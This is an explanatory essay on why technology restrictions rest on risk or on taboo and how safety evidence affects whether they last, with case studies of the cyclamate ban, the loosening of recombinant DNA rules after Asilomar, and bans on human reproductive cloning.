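# Technology restrictions based on risk and on taboo, and how evidence affects their survival

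## Two kinds of reason for restricting a technology

A technology restriction is a law, regulation or professional rule that forbids people to develop, sell or use something they know how to make, or sets conditions for doing so. Some restrictions have no end date, while others are moratoria, pauses during which scientists or governments promise to look at the matter again. Restrictions cover subjects as different as artificial sweeteners, nuclear power stations, human embryos, dangerous viruses and, more recently, some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). People give two kinds of reason for them, either that the technology is likely to hurt someone or that using it would be wrong even if it hurt nobody.

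Philosophers made this distinction in the debate over genetic engineering. *Is Genetic Engineering Wrong Per Se?* divides critics into those who, like Bernard Rollin, fear harm to people, animals and the environment, and those who, like Andrew Dobson and Jeremy Rifkin, regard the practice as wrong whatever its consequences. In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, Gary Comstock calls objections to the process itself intrinsic and objections to its results extrinsic. He finds no justifiable basis for the intrinsic objections and some merit in the extrinsic ones, though not enough to give up genetically modified crops. *Real and metaphorical moral limits in the biotech debate* traces the disagreement to whether the way a thing is made matters morally, or only the thing itself.

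The difference matters for policy because the two kinds of reason seem likely to change differently over time. As safety studies accumulate, each one provides evidence about a predicted harm, but it is hard to see how any of them could provide evidence about whether the act is wrong in itself.

### The lifting condition

The two kinds of reason differ in what finding, if true, would oblige a supporter to give the restriction up. This is the restriction's lifting condition, meaning what someone would have to show, or people would have to agree on, before the restriction ends. The text of the rule sometimes states this condition, but more often one has to work it out from the reasons for the restriction.

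A risk-based restriction is a limit that its supporters justify by a predicted harm, so evidence against the harm counts against the limit. In a hypothetical case, a health ministry withdraws a sleeping pill because rats on high doses developed liver tumours. Ten years later, studies of large numbers of patients find no increase in tumours, and toxicologists discover that the pill harms rats through an enzyme that people lack. A supporter of the withdrawal now has to stop supporting it or give a different reason for it.

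Suppose a rule forbids the sale of human remains, but the trade spreads no disease, nobody robs graves to supply it, everyone whose remains are sold signed a consent form while alive, and the money goes to their heirs. Some supporters would then give up the rule because they had objected only to theft or coercion, which are risks. Others would still object that a dead person is not merchandise, and none of these conditions answers that objection. For them, the rule is a taboo-based restriction, or moralized prohibition, meaning a limit that people justify by claiming that the act is wrong in itself, so that evidence of safety or benefit does not answer it. Calling a restriction a taboo in this sense does not imply that it is unsound.

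People can support the same rule for different kinds of reason, so the rule can be labelled risk-based or taboo-based only when one kind appears in its text or accounts for most of its support. A taboo-based restriction can also end. Someone might persuade those who support a rule out of respect for the dead that a person's own consent settles what that respect requires. But this would take an argument about respect, not laboratory evidence.

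The second group's attitude is consequence insensitivity, the view that an act should be forbidden however small its risks and however large its benefits. Psychologists have studied this attitude under the names "protected values" and "sacred values". In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca describe values that people refuse to trade against others, especially economic ones, and suggest that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. They note that such values cause problems for government agencies, which usually look for the best balance of costs and benefits. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the term "sacred values" for values that a community treats as having an "infinite and transcendental significance" that rules out comparison with ordinary goods, a definition quoted by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues.

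Survey researchers can apply the test to a whole population. In an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about AI in a sample of 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated the jobs twice, first with AI as it is and then with an imagined AI that does the job better than people and costs less. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, so much of the resistance had a lifting condition that better engineering could meet. For clergy, childcare workers and therapists, the imagined improvement made no difference. That fits a taboo but doesn't quite prove one, because someone who doubts that a machine could ever be a good therapist may still object to its performance, even when asked to imagine a better one.

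### Reason, motive and political force

People arguing about restrictions often confuse the reason stated in the rule, the motives of the people who wanted it, and the forces that keep it in place. The American ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, shows how much these can differ.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the risk of cancer as its reason for restricting the sweetener cyclamate. According to the history in its *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980), the agency first approved cyclamate in 1951. In a later study, eight of 60 rats that ate a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin for two years developed bladder tumours. In October 1969 the FDA took cyclamate off its list of substances that experts generally recognise as safe, and by August 1970 it had also stopped the remaining sales under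 drug labels.

The sugar industry had wanted cyclamate off the market for a different reason. Diet drinks had raised their share of the American soft-drink market from 4 to 15 percent between 1963 and 1968, and a dime's worth of substitute could replace a dollar's worth of sugar. *Big Sugar's Sweet Little Lies* (2012), an investigation based partly on the industry's internal papers, reports that sugar companies spent more than $600,000 looking for every conceivable harm from cyclamate. John Hickson, who directed research for the industry's foundation, told the *New York Times* in 1969 that against such a competitor "you'd better find some brickbat you can throw at him." But the rat study that persuaded the FDA came from a laboratory under contract to Abbott Laboratories, the company that sold cyclamate. This is evidence against the idea, which *Big Sugar's Sweet Little Lies* comes close to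 suggesting, that the ban was simply the sugar industry's way of removing a competitor. A supporter's bad motive is only a reason to check the evidence carefully.

The ban has stayed in place for a different reason. Abbott petitioned for approval in 1973 and lost in 1980. The commissioner found that Abbott had failed to show that cyclamate does not cause cancer, and had also failed to show that it does not cause heritable genetic damage. He did not find that it causes cancer. Abbott petitioned again in 1982. W. A. Thomasson's encyclopedia entry *Cyclamate* quotes an FDA committee that concluded in 1984 that the sweetener "is not carcinogenic", and a similar judgement from the National Academy of Sciences a year later. *Cyclamates* (1999), from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, placed it in Group 3, the category for substances that the agency cannot classify as causing cancer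 in humans. Yet in June 2012 the second petition was on the FDA's list of *Petitions Currently Held in Abeyance* (2012), which covers petitions that the FDA considers deficient and does not actively work on. The FDA's page *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food* still lists cyclamates as prohibited.

The lack of a determined applicant probably explains much of this. The patent has expired, and Thomasson reports that few people expected Abbott to sell cyclamate even with permission. Saccharin, the other sweetener in the mixture that the rats ate, was the only artificial sweetener left on the American market when the FDA moved against it in 1977 because of animal studies. Consumers and drinks companies wanted to keep it, as the consumer advocate Michael Jacobson recalls in the Lawrence Journal-World's *The sweet life*, and it stayed on sale with a warning label. That left time for more research,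 and the label was removed after more than 30 human studies, by the FDA's count.

A regulator's incentives can also keep a restriction in place. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts reviews case studies on nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It observes that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. Nobody holds them to account for failing to approve something good. An official with these incentives may leave a sweetener petition undecided for decades without having any moral objection to sweeteners.

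### Mixed forms

Many real restrictions rest on both kinds of reason. Some are two-condition restrictions, which end only once scientists have shown that the technology is safe and society also agrees to it. One example involves heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. According to a Medical Xpress article (2019) on a proposed moratorium, society should revisit the existing prohibitions and consider rescinding them "depending on the evidence and popular opinion". Perfect safety data would meet only the first condition. The second is harder to define, since phrases like "popular opinion" don't specify whose agreement counts or how anyone would know that they had it.

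In other cases people express a moral objection as a concern about risk. Official procedures encourage this. The FDA's hearing on cyclamate dealt with four issues concerning cancer, genetic damage, daily dose and conditions of use. An objection that artificial sweeteners are degrading would have been inadmissible.

Trade law creates the opposite incentive, because it gives a government with weak scientific evidence some reason to defend a restriction on moral grounds. Under Article 2.2 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on health measures, members may not maintain such a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", apart from one stated exception. This requirement is a lifting condition written into law. A separate provision lets members restrict trade where this is necessary to protect public morals, and the European Union relied on it to defend its restrictions on seal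 products. Canada argued that the panel had to identify a risk to the European public's moral concerns about seal welfare. *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes the passage in which the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that argument. The Appellate Body also upheld the finding that the regime was "necessary to protect public morals", according to the WTO's summary of the dispute. Serpin's *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute* reports the concern that governments could use the exception to disguise protectionism.

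Someone who loses one argument about harm and produces another may still be worried about harm, rather than hiding a moral objection. The CSPI, an American consumer group, accepts that the sweetener cyclamate probably does not cause cancer directly. It still advises people to avoid cyclamate because animal studies suggest that it strengthens other carcinogens and harms the testes. Further studies could refute this new reason as well. A better sign of a moral objection is that the objector cannot name any result that would change their mind.

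A moral principle can also contain an empirical premise. No experiment could refute the principle that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without consent. But it condemns a particular technology only if the technology poses a grave risk and the people exposed to it have not agreed, which are both matters of fact. Someone who opposes a technology on this ground, even with complete moral conviction, should still consider the critics' evidence. If the risk turns out to be trivial, the principle still holds but no longer supports the restriction. By the test of the lifting condition, such a restriction is risk-based, even if its supporters argue for it in moral terms.

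### Values inside risk-based rules

Every risk-based restriction also contains a value judgement about how much risk is too much, which toxicology cannot settle. American law on food additives is an unusually clear example. Before 1958, the FDA had to show that an additive was hazardous before it could stop sales. Since then, the maker has had to show that the additive is safe before selling it, so Congress chose to have the maker lose when the evidence is thin. Congress also added the Delaney clause, under which no additive counts as safe if it induces cancer in humans or animals that eat it, however small the risk or large the benefit.

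The Delaney clause is insensitive to consequences in one respect, because a manufacturer cannot escape it by showing that a substance has benefits. But the clause applies only to substances that induce cancer, which must be determined by experiment. The FDA did not invoke it in the cyclamate case because the evidence did not settle whether cyclamate induces cancer.

Even risk-based restrictions involve a choice about how cautious to be. To set an acceptable daily intake for a sweetener, the FDA typically starts from the highest dose that caused no adverse effect in animals and applies a safety factor to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. Biology informs the size of that factor but doesn't settle it, so two people could agree on all the animal data and still disagree about the limit. Risk-based and taboo-based restrictions therefore both depend on values, but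 they differ in what evidence can change. Once people have decided how much risk they will accept, data can show that a technology falls below that level, whereas someone who thinks selling skulls is wrong in itself has not set a level of risk that would make it acceptable.

### The claim and what would count against it

This suggests that risk-based restrictions will fade as safety data accumulate, while moralized ones will not. Two well-known cases seem to fit this prediction. American rules on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, loosened within six years, while many countries still forbid the cloning of human babies. But two cases are weak evidence, and risk-based restrictions could persist despite safety data, or moralized ones could fade as the data accumulate.

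The claim would fail on the risk side if restrictions commonly stayed in force after the bodies competent to judge the hazard had found none. Cyclamate comes close to such a case, but the FDA's 1980 refusal also rested on genetic damage, and the American reviews of 1984 and 1985 dealt only with cancer. On the moral side, the claim would be in trouble if a prohibition gave way as the technology became safer or more useful. The Pacific Standard magazine article *As Technology Gets Better, Ethical Prohibitions on Genetically Modifying Human Embryos Are Getting Weaker* asserts in its title that this is already happening. But it would count against the claim only if the evidence of safety helped weaken the taboo, since a taboo can also weaken because a church loses members or a generation grows up with the technology.

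Some restrictions that survive only appear to be counterexamples. A risk-based restriction should survive if the data show that the danger is real. It may also survive because there are no data, and the restriction itself can be what prevents anyone from collecting them. AI Impacts describes this pattern in solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but this is partly because opponents have blocked even small experiments. In principle, evidence of safety would lift the restriction, but the restriction prevents the research that could provide it.

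The claim would be worthless if its defenders waited to see which restrictions lasted and then called those the moral ones. Anyone testing it has to classify each restriction before looking at how long it survived, based on the reasons its supporters gave and what they said would change their minds.

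## Recombinant DNA: rules that were loosened within six years

To make recombinant DNA, biologists usually start with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome. They cut the loop open with an enzyme, mix it with DNA from another cell, such as a frog's, and put the hybrid loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own.

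In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into *Escherichia coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, thought the bacteria might spread a cancer gene through the population, and he telephoned Berg to object. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz gave up the project and that Berg, who at first saw no real danger, suspended this line of work the following winter. By 1974 easier methods had made such experiments possible for many laboratories. Biologists now also feared that someone might give a common bacterium a toxin gene or antibiotic resistance and that it might escape.

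### A moratorium with a stated end

In June 1973, at a Gordon Conference on DNA and RNA, an informal research meeting, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning those attending voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, warned in the published letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The academy put Berg in charge of a study group.

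In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The pause was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Few restrictions have such explicit conditions for ending them. Both conditions were technical, and they were published at the outset, so nobody has to infer from the restriction's short life that it was based on risk.

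About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and ended the moratorium by the second route. Nobody had shown that the experiments were harmless. Sydney Brenner, from the Molecular Biology Laboratory in Cambridge, England, challenged the audience to say whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. The participants agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated hazard. Physical containment included sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and biological containment meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement on the last morning.

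The hazard estimates were largely guesses. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how one working group sorted experiments with animal DNA into three main levels of hazard and then arbitrarily assigned containment to each. The group put every "shotgun" experiment, in which a plasmid may pick up any fragment of an animal's genome, in the highest class. It was especially wary of mammalian DNA, which seemed more likely to contain human pathogens. Researchers were dismayed, because few laboratories had the facilities for that class. But the estimates concerned how bacteria and viruses behave, so later research could correct them.

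The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference. In June 1976 it issued its own Guidelines, which described four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The Guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest biological level relied on *E. coli* K-12, a strain taken from a Stanford Hospital patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. The higher levels required K-12 that biologists had weakened further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight. NIH prohibited some experiments. The Guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

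### How the rules loosened

Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH in these years, thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he partly blames NIH for the delay that followed, because it had not included a procedure for changing them. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began work on a new version in January 1977. NIH then held two public hearings and extra meetings on viruses and plant diseases, and mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people. The revised Guidelines came out thirty months after the first ones.

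The revised version added the missing procedure for changing the rules, and anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the committee met, the committee debated it in public, and a named official decided. After that, NIH amended the Guidelines about every three months. Johnson (1982) records the main steps in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress.

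| Date | What NIH did |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | Issued the first Guidelines |
| January 1979 | Brought the revised Guidelines into force, with lower containment for most experiments and none for those it judged least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for many experiments with K-12 and let many researchers notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment again, for further host cells, and changed the notification rules |
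| July 1981 | Exempted most work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified the Guidelines but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the exemption of 1981 removed most of the research from the rules.

In April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal from David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group rejected the idea. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules binding and required prior review of certain experiments. Johnson and Talbot, both writing at the time, describe the Guidelines as still mandatory for institutions with NIH money, although Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes them as nonmandatory from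 1981. The restrictions were much reduced, but parts of the Asilomar agreement were still in force when Fredrickson looked back in 1991.

Unlike cyclamate, recombinant DNA had many people who wanted the rules changed. By 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 such projects, and many of the people running them had a reason to ask for lighter rules. The exemption for E. coli K-12 began with a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees, which had to apply the Guidelines at each university.

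### The evidence about K-12

Some of the reassuring evidence was older than the moratorium. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, virologists reviewed the known viruses and found none that had been shown to cause human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine containing live SV40, and the available information suggested no change in their cancer rates, though the participants thought this needed fuller study. At the 1975 conference, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in epidemics of gut infections, and a colleague presented experiments in which K-12 showed a low risk of transferring plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked one panel how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. The first rules were strict despite this evidence, largely because the people writing them were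 not experts on infection.

NIH consulted such experts in June 1977 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. The participants pooled old and new findings to judge whether inserted DNA could turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must survive in the gut, establish itself there, cause disease and spread to other people. A single inserted gene was unlikely to give all these abilities to a strain that had spent fifty years in laboratories. Talbot reports a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserted DNA cannot convert it into a pathogen. Fredrickson more cautiously calls the conversion improbable.

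Besides the risk of an epidemic, one of the Asilomar working groups had warned that a bacterium might make a toxin, or that the foreign DNA might get into an animal's cells and change them. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, designed an experiment to test the second possibility. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours. They put its DNA into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked whether the mice became infected.

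In May 1977, opponents of the research sued in federal court to stop this study (*Mack v. Califano*), and the environmental group Friends of the Earth brought a separate suit against all recombinant DNA research. NIH defended the mouse study with its environmental impact statement on the Guidelines. In March 1978 the court found that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences and refused an injunction. If the plaintiffs had won, they would have blocked one of the few direct tests of the hazard they feared, much as opponents of solar geoengineering have blocked small experiments.

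Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published their results in March 1979. Bacteria that carried the polyoma DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice, whether eaten or injected. Some constructs with two copies of the viral genome could infect mice after injection, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. Cloning the viral DNA in these bacteria had therefore made it less dangerous. The study did not show that cloned viral DNA was inert in every form, and results from a mouse virus might not hold for human viruses.

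Biologists also learned more about how organisms exchange genes without human help. Bacteria pass plasmids to one another, and some viruses pick up genes from the cells they infect. Hybrids of SV40 and another virus had formed on their own in monkey cells that manufacturers used to make vaccines. In 1977 Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator at Stanford, and Shing Chang reported that the enzyme most often used to make recombinant DNA could also cut and rejoin DNA inside living bacteria. If nature already makes such combinations, a laboratory adds less that is new. But Cohen and Chang had shown only that this kind of joining can happen, not that any particular combination, such as a human gene in a gut bacterium, already existed in nature. Gene exchange is also a reason for worry, because K-12 might pass its foreign DNA to a hardier strain.

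Biologists using recombinant DNA to study animal genes discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the instructions for making a protein. Animal cells can remove these interruptions when they read a gene, but bacteria lack the machinery, so most animal genes would not work if simply inserted into *E. coli*. Yi lists this among the reasons NIH relaxed the rules for DNA from higher organisms in late 1978. A complete ban would have delayed the discovery, but containment rules let most of the research continue while scientists were still unsure how dangerous it was.

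### Evidence, legislation and money

In the usual account, which Berg shared, scientists raised an alarm, studied the hazard, found little and relaxed the rules. In an unpublished sequel to his 1974 letter, drafted in February 1978, he wrote that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment." Most of those researchers were not looking for harm, so their studies are weaker evidence of safety than the number suggests. Fredrickson also believed that the first rules were based on an overestimate of the danger, though much of his account concerns lawsuits, hearings and disputes over procedure.

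The historian Susan Wright disputed the usual account, arguing in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists' interests and the threat of legislation shaped the consensus on safety more than data did. The events of 1977 give her argument some support. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, one of which included fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. On 23 February NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed laws, including the penalties. The Falmouth workshop took place four months later, while scientists and their organisations were appealing to Congress. Scientists facing this legislation had a strong reason to reach and publicise a reassuring conclusion. They also had a reason to concentrate on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, the question on which they could be most reassuring.

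Yi emphasises money, concluding that campaigns for deregulation and private ownership helped to relax the Guidelines. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In early 1977 a San Francisco researcher racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, his laboratory kept studying the bacteria before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." But the firms' stake in looser rules was less direct than it might seem, because the Guidelines did not bind private companies. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, also avoided the strictest of them by building its insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells.

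The order of events supports parts of each account. The committee started its revision in January 1977, a month before the first Senate bill and five months before Falmouth, so neither can have prompted it. But there was already political pressure, as senators and city councils had been calling for wider controls since the summer of 1976. NIH published the committee's draft in September 1977, after the workshop. The first loosening, in January 1979, came after an expert review of what was known about K-12, but before the mouse experiments were published and before NIH proposed a programme of risk assessment in April 1979. Wright's argument is strongest for this stage, because the change depended on the judgement of experts at a time when many of their colleagues felt threatened.

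Her argument fits the later stages less well. According to Fredrickson, Congress lost its enthusiasm for legislation during 1977 and 1978. NIH made its larger cuts to the rules in 1980 and 1981, when the threat of legislation had mostly passed and the direct tests were available. Commercial interest was growing by then, and Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, so money may still explain the cuts. The influence of money is hard to separate from that of the evidence, because K-12 was both the best-studied host and the one most laboratories wanted to use, and either influence would have led NIH to exempt it first.

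The 1982 vote is more informative. If the committee had only wanted to free researchers from regulation, it could have accepted the voluntary code, but it kept binding rules and prior review for certain experiments. The committee no longer consisted only of biologists, because NIH had enlarged it to 25 members at the end of 1978 and required at least six of them to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or public health. Scientists had also wanted to get on with their experiments in 1975, when they accepted much stricter rules, so that wish alone cannot explain why the rules changed later. It probably explains why someone was always ready to propose the next change. If mice had caught polyoma from the bacteria in their food, it is hard to imagine NIH exempting K-12 two years later.

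### What the organisers left off the agenda

Evidence about K-12 could have this effect only because the rules concerned questions that such evidence can settle. The organisers of Asilomar had arranged this deliberately. In his opening remarks, Baltimore excluded two subjects from discussion, the use of the technique to alter human beings and its use in weapons. Yi, drawing on the historian Sheldon Krimsky, reports that Baltimore excluded the first because questions of value and politics could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decisions, but the conference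 did not formally discuss the letter.

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who addressed the conference, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was "a social decision." The historian Charles Weiner later wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, 2025). However, *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an article excerpt published by the Genetic Literacy Project, reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the discussion to safety.

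The narrow agenda made the rules easier to revise because each requirement depended on a claim about bacteria, viruses or laboratories. When the claim about K-12 turned out to be too pessimistic, nobody could defend the matching requirement on other grounds. If the Guidelines had also been meant to address whether people should redesign human beings, the Falmouth workshop could have answered only part of the objection, as happened later with heritable genome editing. The committee kept to its narrow task in June 1982, when it refused to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, on the grounds that a 1972 international treaty already covered this.

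The rules were also easier to loosen because they were guidelines, which NIH could amend within months, rather than legislation. At Asilomar the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had worried that recommendations might become legislation. Berg later fought a Californian bill that, as he understood it, would have permanently adopted rules at least as strict as NIH's. Under such a law, only the legislature could have lowered the minimum standard based on the 1976 estimates, even after new findings.

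Critics of Asilomar object that a small group of scientists decided which questions counted. They do not generally dispute the findings about K-12. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argues in an article excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's real legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation. He writes that this model may win public acquiescence for a while but has in the end produced distrust. *CRISPR Democracy*, his article with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the conference "a poor model" for governing gene editing. The criticism is more convincing for human gene editing, where many of the disputed questions are moral, than for laboratory work on bacteria.

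The public had a say on the bacteria in at least one city. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended research at the two higher containment levels and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. Talbot writes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few additions. The residents had no careers in molecular biology to protect, and their recommendation was close to the scientists' own. However, the dispute that led to their appointment was also mainly about safety.

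The other objections remained. In March 1977 Signer said on television, beside Berg, that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place." The same month Jeremy Rifkin and other activists disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences, chanting "we will not be cloned." No study of K-12 could have satisfied these critics, but NIH was able to relax the Guidelines anyway because it had never made their agreement a condition.

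## Human reproductive cloning and the argument from repugnance

Jeremy Rifkin's fellow protesters chanted "we will not be cloned" in 1977, when cloning a person was not yet possible. In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. They had removed the nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg and put in the nucleus of an udder cell from a grown ewe. The egg then developed as if a sperm had fertilised it. The team transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one lamb.

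Reproductive cloning means using this technique, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, to have a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists make an embryo the same way but take cells from it instead of putting it in a womb. Governments still disagree about research cloning. Nearly all of them wanted to forbid reproductive cloning, but for different reasons, which imply different conditions for lifting a ban.

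### A ban with an expiry date

Within days of the news, President Clinton stopped federal funding for attempts to clone human beings and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, an expert panel, ninety days to report on the ethics. The members examined several religious traditions and found that some thinkers considered cloning always wrong, while others would allow it under strict regulation. The members themselves could agree on only one objection, that the technique was not safe. On that ground, *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) called any attempt to create a child by cloning morally unacceptable "at this time". The members thought that psychological harm to the child and damage to society's values might justify a ban later, but that these concerns were more speculative and needed further debate.

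The Commission therefore asked Congress for a ban with a sunset clause, under which it would expire after three to five years unless legislators renewed it. Before then, an oversight body would report on the technique and on the ethical questions "in light of public understandings at that time". The proposal left open whether the country would then permit cloning or ban it permanently. The Commission also held that the state should limit such a private decision only if the benefits clearly outweigh the loss of privacy, so those who want the ban must justify it. The restriction was risk-based by the test of the lifting condition, though the members left room for someone to add a second condition later.

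Clinton announced a bill along these lines on 9 June 1997. A draft among the Domestic Policy Council papers required the Commission to report after four and a half years on whether to continue the prohibition.

Critics with little else in common attacked the expiry date. The campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and predicted that it would lapse at about the time commercial cloning began. Leon Kass, a physician and professor of social thought at the University of Chicago, objected on philosophical grounds. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), expanded from a June 1997 magazine essay, he wrote that the Commission had given no agreed reason to object to cloning once it carried little risk of bodily harm. He was right, but this is a fault in the proposal only if there is some other good reason to object, and the Commission had declined to assume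 that there was one.

### Dignity in the international texts

International bodies opposed reproductive cloning on grounds of dignity rather than risk. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (November 1997) named it as an example of a practice contrary to human dignity, which states should not permit. Two months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a binding treaty for signature, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). Article 1 prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and Article 2 rules out exceptions. The treaty entered into force in March 2001 for the states that had ratified it. It has no review date, although a state may withdraw.

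The protocol's preamble condemns the "instrumentalisation" of human beings, meaning their use as mere tools, before it mentions medical, psychological and social difficulties. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) goes further, stating that cloning would not be sufficiently justified even in a hypothetical future case where nobody was using the cloned child as a tool. Few official documents come so close to stating consequence insensitivity outright. The same paragraph also makes the factual claim that people whose genes combine at random are likely to be freer than people whose genes someone else has chosen. No evidence existed for or against this claim, because there were no cloned people to study.

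The United Nations sought a worldwide treaty on human cloning but settled for a non-binding declaration. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly voted by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to call on states to ban human cloning in all its forms, "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. In speeches after the vote, China, India, France and the United Kingdom said that they opposed reproductive cloning but had voted against the text because it also covered research cloning, or because states could read it that way. The British delegate blamed the words "human life" for this. Singapore's delegate said that states still unanimously supported a ban on reproductive cloning, and complained that others had hijacked the plan for a treaty.

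The same dispute helps explain why the United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives voted in July 2001 to outlaw human cloning for any purpose, and the Guttmacher Institute reported early the next year that the Senate was still considering its options. In 2007 the House rejected, by 204 votes to 213, a narrower bill that would not have restricted research cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The FDA had claimed in a 1998 letter that existing law gave it authority over attempts to clone a child. By about 2015 seventeen states had banned such attempts, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. A gap in the law therefore need not mean that a taboo is weak, since members of Congress who agreed that nobody should clone a child could not agree on what else the law should forbid.

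### An objection meant to survive success

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences recommended banning reproductive cloning for at least five years, on medical grounds alone. Six months later the President's Council on Bioethics, a new panel chaired by Kass, tried to supply the reasons he had found missing in 1997. Russo reported in *US council* that all 17 members backed a ban on cloning to produce children but split 10 to 7 over a moratorium on research cloning.

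The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) begins with safety. In experiments on six species, more than 89 percent of the cloned embryos transferred never came to birth, and many of the animals born alive were abnormal. In one cattle study, just under a third of the pregnant cows died of complications. The Council's main argument, which did not depend on these figures, was that finding out whether human cloning is safe requires trying it on a child who cannot consent. Such a trial would be ethical only if the risk were extremely low, arguably no higher than in ordinary conception. Success in animals could not establish that the risk to humans was this low, because the same technique had given very different results in different species. The Council concluded that there seems to be no ethical way to find out whether cloning can become safe.

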